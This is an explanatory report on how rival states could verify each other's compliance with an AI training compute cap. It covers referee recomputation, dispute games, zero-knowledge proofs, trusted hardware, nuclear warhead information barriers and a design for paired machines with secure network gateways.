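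The referee would have to decide what to announce when a recomputation does not match. Cankaya lists false information about how the computation was run, a technical fault and false claims about the work itself as possible causes. The referee can safely announce that the two results differ. The recomputation does not show whether the mismatch was an error or intentional, so the referee could not announce on that basis alone that Arvia cheated.

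Even a pass-or-fail result can leak information. A malicious device can deliberately cause a fault to send its owner one bit, so Cankaya wants the states to agree on a fault rate above which they would suspect an attack. He leaves open where the Verifier's end of the communication link would be. If it were in or near Arvia's data centre, Belmark would need a way to detect messages that Arvia had blocked.

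### The one-step check when the inputs are secret

If the inputs were public and the results had to match bit for bit, the one-step check would be the easiest task to make trustworthy, because any university with a suitable computer could repeat it within hours. Others would soon catch a captured referee that gave a false answer, so the referee's nationality and reputation would hardly matter, and Arvia and Belmark could use one that neither of them liked. Custody of the hashes is just as easy to share, but a custodian decides much less.

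Secret inputs remove much of this advantage. Suppose the disputed operation uses a matrix of 4,096 by 14,336 weights in a model with eight billion. Publishing the inputs would reveal about 59 million weights, or 0.7% of the model. Arvia might accept that once to clear its name, but Belmark could then start disputes just to collect more weights. The reruns that come before any dispute would reveal more, because each of the 300 draws requires a complete checkpoint, which contains the whole model.

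The check would therefore have to take place in a sealed room, so outsiders could no longer make it trustworthy by repeating it. Belmark would have to trust that the machine did the calculation and that the referee reported the result truthfully. Arvia would have to trust that only the result left the room. A captured referee could falsely report a match, and nobody outside would have the data to contradict it.

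The one-step check would still be easier to correct than an inspection or a judgement about a secret program. The commitments fix its inputs, so Arvia could load the same data into another machine a year later, in front of a different team, and a machine that ran the step correctly would give the same bits. Repeating the check would work only while Arvia keeps the data and the two states can agree on who may be in the room. Each repetition would make Belmark more confident in the result, but it would also give someone another chance to steal Arvia's model, which no later check could undo.

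## Could the two states check a proof themselves and need no referee?

The one-step check needs a referee only because Arvia won't show Belmark the inputs. Arvia could narrow the disputed step until it is small enough to publish, and let every state recompute it. Or it could keep the inputs secret and give Belmark a mathematical proof that it computed the step correctly, which Belmark would check on its own computer.

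### Publishing the disputed step

Publishing a whole operation in each dispute would reveal too much, because each matrix holds 0.7% of the model and fewer than 140 disputes would give all of it away. But Arun and colleagues note that the parties can go on dividing an operation as far as they like. With a matrix of 4,096 by 14,336 weights, each entry in the result is a sum of 4,096 products, added in a fixed order. Two parties that disagree about an entry can compare their running totals, halving the disputed part of the sum twelve times until one multiplication and one addition remain. Arvia would then publish one weight, one input number and one running total, and anyone could check the sum by hand. Belmark would need billions of disputes to collect the model this way.

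Arvia would have to add a random string to each number before hashing it. A number in a 16-bit format has only 65,536 possible values, so Belmark could otherwise hash them all and see which one matched Arvia's hash. A dispute over a part of the graph that reads the training batch would also expose a small piece of the training data instead of a weight, and a dispute over the graph's structure would expose part of the model's design.

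The larger limitation is that publication does not provide the missing second party. Belmark still depends on the machine in the guarded room, and if that machine is rigged to copy Arvia's answer, there will be no disputed step to publish.

### What a zero-knowledge proof is

Arvia would produce a zero-knowledge proof alone, without a second party, to establish a statement such as "the committed program, run on the committed data, turns the checkpoint with this hash into the checkpoint with that hash." *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the properties such a proof must have. Completeness means that if the statement is true, an honest Prover can always produce a proof that the Verifier accepts. Soundness means that if the statement is false, no Prover with realistic computing power can get a proof accepted, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means the Verifier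 learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true.

A short proof can be enough to check a long computation, because checking a result can take much less work than recomputing it. Suppose the claim is that multiplying two large *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B* gives *C*. Recomputing the product takes about *n*³ multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random list of numbers *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about 3*n*². If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems use more elaborate tests of this kind, in which the Prover commits to the matrices and shows that they pass the test at random points, so the checker never sees the matrices.

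The test works only in exact arithmetic. When a chip rounds after each operation, *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* are rounded differently and can differ even if *C* is right. Most systems therefore prove a whole-number version of the model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) converts a 32-billion-weight language model this way, and the converted model picks the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original at 86.3% of positions. That might be acceptable in a chatbot, but Arvia's committed checkpoints came from ordinary rounded arithmetic, so a whole-number proof would not match them even if Arvia were honest. Arvia could train in 8-bit whole numbers from the start, but Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, say that no frontier model has been pre-trained entirely that way. Without whole-number training, the proof has to reproduce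 every rounding, which takes much more computation.

Soundness also depends on mathematical problems that nobody is known to have solved. A state that had secretly solved one could forge proofs, so rivals would probably argue hard over which proof system to use. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes proofs built on hash functions alone as plausibly safe even against quantum computers.

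### What proofs cost now

*Verde*, by Arun and colleagues, cites proving times of over a minute for one pass through a network with 125 million weights and about 15 minutes for one training step. The second figure comes from a 2024 system called Kaizen, and Liang and colleagues report it for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. Proving time depended heavily on the method, since *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) gives less than a second per update for another system on a network with ten million weights.

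Proofs of inference (running a finished model) have since become much faster to produce. *DiFR* (2025) cited 2,646 seconds per token for one general-purpose system on a seven-billion-weight model. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which hides the weights and handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Anyone can check one of its proofs in about 20 seconds on an ordinary processor.

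| System | What it proves | Proving time | Multiple of the plain computation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-weight model | 803 s | not given | Xia and colleagues |
| Sable | 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-weight model | 92.5 s | 41–50 | Solberg |
| FlashProve | Up to 1,024 tokens through a 400-billion-weight model that uses 17 billion per token | 110 tokens/s | 72–94 | Help Net Security |
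| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step, 3–13 billion weights | 122–249 s | about 1,000 | Xia and colleagues |

Sable is not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of its proofs would leak a secret model's weights, so it suits models that are already public. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's design. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned that the time it takes to produce a proof might also leak information about the weights. Arvia could probably deal with that by releasing every proof after a fixed delay.

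Checks become much faster if the Verifier accepts a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds for a seven-billion-weight model, then tested a method that commits to the same computation in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals a sample of the numbers inside it. This method's guarantee doesn't rest on cryptographic assumptions alone, and the revealed sample includes weights.

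Training proofs are far less advanced because they must cover every intermediate number in the backward calculation and the update as well as the forward pass. VeriLoRA covers only fine-tuning in which a small add-on changes and the original weights stay fixed. Even so, one step on a seven-billion-weight model uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, so the system must work through the layers one at a time. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, also for small add-ons only.

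Suppose Belmark picks 300 of Arvia's 100,000 training steps at random, or 0.3% of the run, and Arvia proves each one. At VeriLoRA's multiple of 1,000, the proofs would take three times as much computing as the run itself. If training proofs matched FlashProve's multiple, they would take about a quarter as much as the run. A state that wanted an agreement badly might accept the extra computing, but nobody has shown that training proofs can be made that efficient.

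Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving how a finished model performs instead of how it was trained. The Prover commits to the model, the auditor then chooses test material, and the Prover proves the model's score on it. Their prototype proved the main operations for a 13-billion-weight model in 131 seconds, and this time doesn't depend on how long the training took. This would suit an agreement about what models can do, but Arvia could pass with a model trained far over the compute cap. The secrecy guarantee also holds only if the auditor follows the procedure, and Arvia could hardly assume that Belmark would.

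### Proving only the disputed operation

A proof of one operation would take far less computation than a proof of a whole step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have designed, but not built, a system that uses such proofs. The trainer commits to a tree of hashes for six tensors in every layer at every step. The auditor then picks a step, a tensor and some of its entries at random. The trainer reruns that part on its own chips and proves in zero knowledge that the entries follow from other committed values.

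Proof systems measure work in constraints, the equations that a proof must satisfy. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that imitating one rounded multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints, and that one GPU can prove about a million constraints per second. Multiplying 2,048 rows of numbers by a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix would take about 5 × 10¹³ constraints, or 14 hours on 1,024 GPUs. Checking only 4,605 random entries would take about 20 seconds and cost about $12. Even with sampling, checking a whole training step of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, would take seven hours and cost about $14,000.

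The design also relaxes the demand for bitwise reproducibility. Because the proof imitates the rounding of the chips that Arvia used, those chips need only give the same result each time they repeat a calculation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that making results repeatable in this way slowed eight H100s by 1.6–8.2%, whereas OPEN-1B ran at a fifth of normal speed. However, each type of chip would need its own set of arithmetic rules. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call a proof of the backward calculation their riskiest milestone, since nobody has produced one for a full language model in rounded arithmetic. They also say their figure for proving speed may be optimistic.

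Random sampling can miss errors when few of a tensor's entries are false. If 1% are false, 4,605 random checks will miss them all about once in 10²⁰ attempts, but if only one in 10,000 is false, the same number of checks will miss them all 63% of the time. A dispute game will find even a single wrong entry every time, provided an honest second party has done the same calculation.

The two methods would work well together. The machine in the guarded room would rerun the segment, and a dispute game would narrow any mismatch to one entry. Arvia would then prove in zero knowledge that the entry is correct. For a sum of 16,384 products, this proof takes about 1.5 million constraints, or a second or two on one GPU. Linking the numbers to their commitments would take additional work. The states would need to choose the hash function before training, because each SHA-256 calculation inside a proof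 takes about 7,500 constraints, compared with 75 for a hash designed for such proofs.

Under this arrangement nobody has to referee the last step, and because the proof reveals nothing, Arvia no longer has an innocent reason to refuse to cooperate. Belmark gains less, because it still depends on the machine in the room to detect a mismatch. Cankaya prefers guarded recomputation for now and treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback for when they mature. But if Arvia keeps its records, the commitments could still be used after the machine is gone. Belmark could demand proofs years later, when they take less computation, and a forgery that the machine missed would then fail.

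### The same idea with nuclear warheads

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version of such a proof for arms control in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). An inspector wants to know whether an object that a country submits for dismantling is a real warhead, but must not learn how the warhead is built. The protocol compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

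Neutrons pass through an object and reach a bank of detectors behind it. The pattern they leave would reveal the design, so the host country secretly loads the detectors beforehand with the reverse of the pattern it expects, using low counts where many neutrons will arrive and high counts where few will. If the object is genuine, the two patterns add up to the same total everywhere, apart from random variation, and the inspector sees a blank image.

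The host could cheat by submitting a fake and loading one set of detectors to suit it. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets that it claims are identical, and the inspector chooses at random which goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the submitted object. Half the time, the doctored set is behind the real warhead and the image is not blank. After five rounds, a cheating host has about a 3% chance of escaping detection. The detectors record neutrons as bubbles in a gel, so neither side has to trust the other's electronics.

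The 2014 results came from computer simulations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then built the apparatus and described it in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). The apparatus could tell different arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes apart without revealing them. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) tested a related method that uses high-energy photons and a foil of secret composition to scramble the measurement. The method distinguished mock warheads containing depleted uranium from hoaxes containing lead. Neither experiment used a real warhead.

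The neutron protocol shows that two rivals can compare secrets without a referee who sees them, but the comparison only establishes whether an item matches a reference. If the host supplied a fake as the reference warhead, every matching fake would pass. The inspector would need some other reason to believe the reference was real, such as having picked it at random from a deployed missile.

### What a proof leaves open

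Arvia's commitments have the same weakness as the reference warhead. A valid proof shows that the committed numbers are consistent with each other, but not that they came from the monitored chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, like Cankaya, would rely on devices that record the network traffic. In theory, a proof can include such outside evidence. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that no zero-knowledge proof works for every computation that relies on answers from outside, but that one becomes possible if the source signs each answer cryptographically. A recording device's signature would show whose key signed the record, but somebody would still have to check that nobody had rewired the device.

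The states would also have to agree on the program. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the program secret from the auditor but have each proof include a running total of FLOP, which must stay below the cap. The same method could show that a public classifier flags less than an agreed share of the training data. A proof can therefore replace a human reader wherever the states can write the rule as a calculation, though they would have to negotiate the rule and trust the classifier.

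Proofs are least helpful when they fail, because a failure doesn't show whether the cause was cheating or a hardware error. Chips sometimes make silent errors, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put at about one per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a run on 50,000 chips for 93 days would have between 1,100 and 11,000 errors. If each affected a different one of Arvia's 100,000 steps, a random sample of 300 steps would include about 3 to 33 bad ones. Even if Arvia were honest, it could not prove those steps, because the results it committed to are wrong. Belmark would see only that no valid proof had arrived. To learn why, it would have to ask for the data that the proof was meant to keep secret. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on stages of disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice.

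## Could both states trust one machine?

The machine in the guarded room recomputes samples of Arvia's training run from secret checkpoints. Proofs of training still take too much computing to replace it. If both states trusted the machine, they would need no other referee for the arithmetic.

### Two demands on one device

Belmark has to believe that the machine computes correctly, and Arvia has to believe that it leaks nothing. Engineers who design equipment for inspecting nuclear warheads call the first check authentication and the second certification. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) explains that an inspector authenticates a device by establishing that it works as expected and that nobody has tampered with it. The host, who owns the warhead, certifies the device by establishing that it is safe to use near weapons and neither stores nor transmits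 secrets. Jointly trusted hardware is a device that passes both checks, which in the guarded room would mean authentication by Belmark and certification by Arvia.

Either test alone is easy to pass, since each state would trust a machine from its own factory. But each side's test can undermine the other's. To certify the machine, Arvia might want to open it without Belmark's inspectors present, which would give Arvia a good opportunity to tamper with it. Kütt and Glaser (2019) point out in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that Belmark might want to examine the machine after the inspection to authenticate it. That examination could expose Arvia's secrets, which the machine will have held by then.

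Designers try to ease this conflict by shrinking the trusted computing base, the set of hardware and software that a party must trust for a check to be sound. This is hard when the check involves training a large AI model.

### Secure enclaves in commercial chips

The most readily available candidate is the secure enclave, a protected area of a commercial processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Some AI chips already have this feature, called confidential computing. Arvia would load its encrypted checkpoint into an enclave running a program that both states had approved. The chip would then hash the program it had loaded and sign the hash with a private key that is supposed never to leave the chip. Belmark would check this signed statement, called an attestation, by verifying the signature and comparing the hash with that of the approved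 program.

A valid signature shows only that somebody had a valid key. In commercial designs, the manufacturer uses a master key to vouch for each chip's key. If it vouched for a key on an ordinary computer, that computer could sign false attestations that looked genuine. If the manufacturer were in Arvia, Belmark would fear such forgeries, and if it were in Belmark, Arvia would fear a hidden way into the enclave. The two states could split the master key so that neither could use it alone, but somebody would still have to make the chips and put the private keys in them. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, or even their own.

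People with physical access to the machines have broken commercial enclaves. That is a serious weakness here, because Arvia owns the building and could work on the chips for months in a state laboratory. Guards could prevent this, but the states would then be relying on the guards more than on the enclave.

Baker and colleagues include on-chip security features among six largely independent layers of verification. These features could give the clearest view of what a chip does and leave the smallest margin of error. The drawbacks Baker and colleagues list include untrusted suppliers, unsolved technical problems and the possible need to replace insecure chips.

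### Purpose-built devices and guarded clusters

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) are a proposal to put a purpose-built security device beside the AI chip. The device would intercept the data that the chip exchanges with other chips and check it against the declared use. The guarantees are "flexible" because the states could change the device's rules by updating its software. Baker and colleagues treat FlexHEGs as a kind of network tap that both sides would vet. Engineers can design such a device with security as the top priority. They could add some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest would require new hardware around the chip.

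If the design were public, engineers from both states could search it for flaws, but they still would not know whether the factory had followed it. Baker and colleagues list checking whether a scan of a chip's layout matches the code that describes its design as an open research problem.

Even a perfect match might not be enough. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only its dopants, the traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts electricity. The change added no components and left the layout unchanged, and he calls it nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. A purpose-built device also depends on other chips. For example, a device that taps an optical cable needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into bits. According to Cankaya, securing such a processor's supply chain takes years even when a country must satisfy only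 its own security agencies.

Physical security could make up for some of what inspection can't establish. Baker and colleagues propose trusted clusters, small groups of AI chips that both states physically secure and use for checking. A chip with a hidden transmitter does little harm in a shielded room if no unmonitored cable leads out and both sides search everyone who leaves. Arvia would then worry less about leaks, though how much less would depend partly on where the building stood. But guards can't stop a chip from giving wrong answers if somebody altered it before it arrived.

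A trusted cluster would be smaller than the data centres it checked, but still large. If Arvia's run used 50,000 chips, a cluster that reran the 300 sampled segments, or 3% of the run, would need 1,500 similar chips to keep pace. An H100, for example, has about 80 billion transistors, and Belmark would have to trust that no one had tampered with any of the transistors that mattered.

### Thirty years of information barriers

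Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked since the late 1980s on how to use an object's radiation to confirm that it is a real warhead without revealing the design. This is a version of the same problem that needs far less computing. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, analyses it and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail.

There are two ways to set the test. An attribute system checks agreed properties, such as whether the object contains more than 2 kg of plutonium. A template system compares the object with a recording from a reference warhead, and somebody has to store that recording securely.

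The Trilateral Initiative of 1996–2002, in which Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency looked for ways to verify material from weapons, produced several information barriers. American laboratories built a system that checked six attributes of plutonium and displayed only yes or no. They demonstrated it to Russian officials at Los Alamos in August 2000, according to Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. Four computers collected data from the detectors and a fifth combined the results. All five had commercial Intel processors and ran DOS or Windows. The demonstration could show the Russians that the system gave the right answers, but it could not show that the computers contained no hidden switch.

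The Russian nuclear centre at Sarov designed its own barrier with support from two American laboratories. The barrier tested for plutonium, a mass above 2 kg and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1. The Initiative ended before the builders had finished or certified the device. The two governments approved more work, and in June 2009 the builders demonstrated the device to a joint Russian and American audience, using several kilograms of plutonium reference material. They ran it in secure and open modes.

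Much of the work on attributes was meant for Mayak, a Russian store for plutonium from dismantled weapons. Russia eventually decided to convert warhead cores to an unclassified form before storing them there, which left no secret for a barrier to protect. Yan and Glaser note that nobody could then verify that the plutonium had come from warheads. No inspector used the attribute systems on warhead components at Mayak.

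In 2007, the United Kingdom and Norway started the first project in which a state with nuclear weapons and one without developed an information barrier together. Their first prototype detected cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapons material, and their second measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. For trials they built a mock bomb called Odin, with harmless substitutes for plutonium, so that they could discuss the technical questions without touching on secrets. They used a simple 8-bit microcontroller and published the software and circuit diagrams. But the microcontroller was a modern commercial part made by someone else, and the diagrams didn't show what was inside it.

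Chinese researchers completed their own barrier in 2011, also with six plutonium attributes. Yan and Glaser found that almost every nuclear-weapon state had experience designing barriers, but that no common standards existed. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, an article about the neutron protocol that Glaser helped design, quotes him as saying that the problem persists partly because the warhead's owner will insist on using its own electronics.

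Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that no barrier had ever satisfied both sides at once. They attributed this to distrust of the electronics, since all the existing devices relied on fairly complex hardware or software, much of it proprietary. Cankaya, quoting a review he does not name, writes that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system." The barriers may well have been free of hidden switches, but their builders could not prove this to a rival.

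### Older and simpler electronics

Kütt and Glaser built a barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, has 4,237 transistors, and hobbyists have mapped every one from photographs. A chip this limited leaves little room for a hidden program. The chip also dates from the 1970s, so nobody could plausibly have planted a flaw in it to defeat a warhead inspection that no one had yet designed.

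Their prototype sorts gamma rays by energy into twelve bins and compares the counts with a template's. For each bin, it squares the difference and divides by the template's count. It adds the twelve results and fails the object if the total is above an agreed limit. In 150 measurements of a valid test object and 150 of an invalid one, the totals never overlapped. Each measurement took two to three minutes, and the software fitted into about 4,000 bytes. The test objects were weak laboratory sources that differed only by a little added caesium-137.

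The inspector would still have to know that the chip was genuinely old, or at least that it matched the original design. Kütt and Glaser planned to study X-ray microscopy as a way to check this, and considered putting the program on punched cards so that people could inspect it more easily. The 6502 device also depended on newer parts, including a commercial high-voltage module.

Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) object in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that a vintage computer still runs stored software, which somebody has to authenticate. They built an information barrier with no processor, using about 500 components such as resistors and single transistors. Each component is around a centimetre in size, so that either side can X-ray it or cut it open. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal from the detector.

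The device sends neutrons through an object and counts only those that arrive within two agreed intervals. Uranium-235 absorbs many of the neutrons in one interval, while neither uranium isotope in the test absorbs strongly in the other. The ratio of the two counts therefore indicates how much uranium-235 is present. In tests, the ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a depleted-uranium fake, a difference of six times the measurement uncertainty. A foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam prevents the inspector from inferring the design from the counts.

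Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could swap a component at the factory or during shipping, and that they have not worked out how to authenticate the detector, the cables or the neutron source. They tested simple plates, not anything shaped like a warhead. Making the device measure something else requires changing its circuits.

These designs gained trust by giving up computing power, and AI checks need a lot of it. Even if a 6502 could do one floating-point operation in every cycle, a million per second, it would take about 76 billion years to rerun the 300 segments. But it could do the last step of a dispute game. An Apple IIe could probably recompute one disputed entry of a matrix product in under a minute, not counting checking the hashes. Arvia and Belmark might build a tiny machine they both trusted to settle the final sum, but they would still have to trust the 1,500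 modern chips that found the mismatch.

### Random selection and destructive inspection

Taking a chip apart to examine it destroys it, so the states can examine only a sample. In one American barrier project of 2005–2008, the builders used ordinary commercial parts and bought them blind, meaning the seller didn't know what they were for, which made it harder to slip in altered ones. They then chose at random which parts went to the laboratory and which into the device, so nobody could know beforehand where a part would end up.

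Suppose Arvia supplies 100 circuit boards for the checking machine and has altered five of them. Belmark picks 20 at random and takes them apart. All five altered boards escape only if they are among the 80 it leaves alone. The probability of this is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32,

so Belmark finds at least one altered board with a probability of about 68%. For a 95% chance it would have to destroy 45 boards.

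That calculation assumes that Belmark's laboratory always recognises an altered board. If it recognises one only half the time, the chance of finding any falls to 41%. If no examination can detect the alteration, as with a sufficiently subtle change of dopants, the chance is zero even if Belmark destroys all 100. Comparing boards with each other doesn't help if the factory altered them all in the same way.

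Sampling is also poor at finding a single altered part. If one board in 100 is bad, the same inspection finds it only 20% of the time. One altered board may be enough for a leak, whereas falsifying the results of a whole cluster would probably take many.

*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes a more demanding rule. The inspector supplies *n* copies of an instrument, the host takes apart all but two, and the two sides use the remaining copies interchangeably. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance of an undetected substitution at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 0.5% for 20 copies. This is the chance that, if the inspector altered two copies, both are left. If one altered copy is enough to steal a secret, the chance that it is left is 2/*n*, or 10% for 20 copies.

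The rule of destroying 18 of every 20 suits cheap instruments, but applying it to AI chips would mean buying 15,000 to end up with 1,500. The host would also have to search billions of transistors in each of the 13,500 chips it took apart. According to Kowitt and colleagues, current inspection techniques cannot rule out undeclared logic in integrated circuits with features of around 50 nanometres, and an H100's features are smaller.

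### Should researchers keep trying?

Cankaya recommends giving very low priority to general-purpose processors or AI chips that two rival states could both trust. He argues that no inspection can prove a chip contains nothing hidden, and that nuclear researchers tried for three decades without success on anything beyond extremely minimal chips. He also wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, but new AI hardware takes years to arrive. His design lets each side rely on its own processors. The only parts both must trust are analogue ones they can inspect, such as fused glass fibres that split a beam of light.

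Baker and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to pay for further research, pilot projects and attempts to break the designs. They outline plausible ways to address every implementation problem they identified, but concede that states could probably get around both the on-chip and the off-chip devices until that research makes substantial progress. Yan and Glaser similarly proposed that an international network of laboratories develop a barrier for warhead inspections that both sides could authenticate, and test it on a common reference object.

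The two camps disagree partly about how much time states would have to prepare. An agreement reached in a crisis would have to use the chips already in data centres, which makes Cankaya's objection very hard to answer. With ten years, states could design a small security chip together, watch its manufacture and destroy a large share of each batch. They might then trust it for hashing or comparing results. The nuclear record gives little reason to think they would come to trust a modern AI chip in the same way.

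Baker and colleagues also argue that no device has to be perfect if there are six layers of verification, because a cheat would have to get past all of them. This works well for Belmark, which needs only one layer to catch Arvia, but it is much less reassuring for Arvia, because a single faulty device with access to its secrets could leak them even if all the others worked.

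## Could each state run its own machine and compare the answers?

Neither state can be sure of a modern chip that someone else built. Cankaya avoids this problem by having each state put its own machine in the sealed room. The machines repeat the same work on the same data, and a result leaves the room only if both produce it. Belmark can believe the result because its own machine computed it, and Arvia can believe that the output hides no other information because its own machine produced the same output.

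### One challenge from start to finish

Cankaya's draft follows one request to a chatbot through the system. A check on training would go through much the same sequence. Suppose that Belmark wants to check ten steps of Arvia's run:

1. During the run, network taps hash the checkpoints and batches of data that pass through them. Both states receive the hashes. Arvia computes them again from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the taps sent nothing else.
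2. Arvia stores the data behind the hashes and writes a manifest, a list of what each group of hashes represents.
3. Belmark later picks the hashes it wants to check and sends its choice into the sealed room over a one-way link.
4. Arvia supplies the matching data, and fibre splitters give both machines identical copies.
5. Each machine hashes the data and compares the results with the commitments. It then repeats the ten steps, compares its weights with the ones Arvia declared, and runs any program the states have agreed on to screen the work for violations.
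6. The machines compare their verdicts. If the verdicts match, the result leaves the room and both states get a copy. If they differ, nothing leaves, and the states have to find out why.

The message can be very short. It could contain only the hashes Belmark asked about if the segment passes, or only the hashes of the suspicious data if it fails. Belmark already has both sets of hashes. Keeping the message short matters because Belmark's machine handles Arvia's actual weights, and Cankaya warns that even a leak of a few bits could do harm.

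He thinks the room could be as small as three server racks, which two states could guard far more carefully than a whole data centre. Three racks might be enough for chatbot requests, but a ten-step segment of Arvia's run takes about 11,000 GPU-hours, so each state would need its own cluster of about 1,500 chips in the room.

Training also makes the taps harder to place. When a cluster serves a chatbot, taps at its edge capture the requests and the answers. During training, most of the data moves between chips inside the cluster, on links so fast that the taps would probably have to sample the traffic. A tap on the links between racks can also miss traffic that stays within one rack, as Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. In a reply to a reader of the draft, Cankaya suggested starting with checks on how developers use finished models, and auditing the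 models until checks on training are ready. Arvia and Belmark would therefore need the design to do more than its inventor yet claims it can.

### The parts that both states inspect

Cankaya keeps digital logic out of the parts that carry data between the machines, so that no program can be hidden in them. The simplest fibre splitter is two glass strands fused together, which send part of the light each way. Either state can examine a splitter under a microscope, or replace it with a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

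The one-way link that carries Belmark's challenges has a laser at one end and only a light detector at the other. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, sits between them. Arvia can also put splitters on the link and watch for any light going backwards.

Outgoing messages need more care. A splitter shows Arvia the bits Belmark's machine sends, but the machine could hide extra information in their timing or in tiny changes of wavelength. Arvia therefore turns the light into an electrical signal and sends the message again with its own laser, at times it chooses. This removes the hidden signals but gives Arvia a chance to alter the message, so another splitter returns a copy of what Arvia sent to Belmark's machine, which compares it with the original.

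If the copy is wrong, Belmark's machine has to send an alarm from a sealed room whose only exit Arvia controls. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel among the unsolved problems. A digital signature on each message would let Belmark detect a change, though Arvia could still block the message. The states would need a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message, because otherwise Belmark's machine could hide data in its choice of signature.

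Engineers already compare the outputs of redundant computers in aircraft, railways and spacecraft, though mostly to catch faults rather than sabotage. Cankaya's closest precedent is TrustGuard, a small device that repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic before releasing the results. Its prototype circuit was described in only 3,543 lines. But TrustGuard relies on one trusted device. SAFER PATH, another precedent he cites, used 30 identical processor cores on a single chip. Neither tested whether machines built by rivals would fail in different ways.

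### Why the fast computer is not told the expected answer

Even Belmark may not be able to build a fast AI computer that it fully trusts. GPUs fast enough to repeat a training step are too complex to check thoroughly, and simpler devices that can be checked are far too slow. Cankaya therefore splits each state's machine into two parts. A small trusted device, perhaps built on a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture, stores Arvia's claims and makes the comparisons. It sends the heavy computing to ordinary AI chips, which nobody has to trust.

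The trusted device gives those chips the starting checkpoint, the data and the program, but not the final checkpoint that Arvia declared. Chips rigged to favour Arvia could return the declared checkpoint if they had it, but without it they can produce a match only by doing the calculation. So Belmark could even use chips bought from Arvia. This protection is strong when the answer is billions of weights, but weak when the answer is only "pass" or "fail", because a rigged chip could guess right half the time.

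Belmark can also match Arvia's rounding more easily if it uses the same model of chip. Cankaya proposes that Arvia record the type of chip, the software versions, the batch sizes and how it divided the work between chips. Belmark could then repeat the arithmetic in the same order, or imitate it in software on other hardware, so Arvia would not have to train in a slow fixed order. He has shown this for the outputs of a language model with four billion weights.

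A reader of Cankaya's draft objected that every library, compiler and custom program in a training system would have to give repeatable results at the same time, and that any update could break this. Cankaya replied that common software for running finished models already gives repeatable results. The reader accepted this for running models but not for training them. Donaghy and colleagues showed with their model OPEN-1B that repeatable training is possible, though so far only slowly and at small scale.

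### A gateway for all of a cluster's traffic

Arvia could run undeclared work on the monitored chips, but it would have little use for the results until they left the building. Cankaya and colleagues designed a "secure gateway device" for every data link between a cluster and the outside world. It hashes all the data that passes through it and removes places where either side could hide a message.

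Network traffic has many places to hide data. The sender can freely choose some of the contents of each packet's header, such as the port number that identifies a connection. Choosing between ports 5000 and 5001 sends one hidden bit. At a thousand connections a second, that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day.

The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right place. A state that controlled the random numbers could use them to send messages, so the two states generate them jointly, with the same commit-and-reveal method they could use to draw segments. Both states watch the output through splitters to confirm that the gateway used those numbers. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information in their timing.

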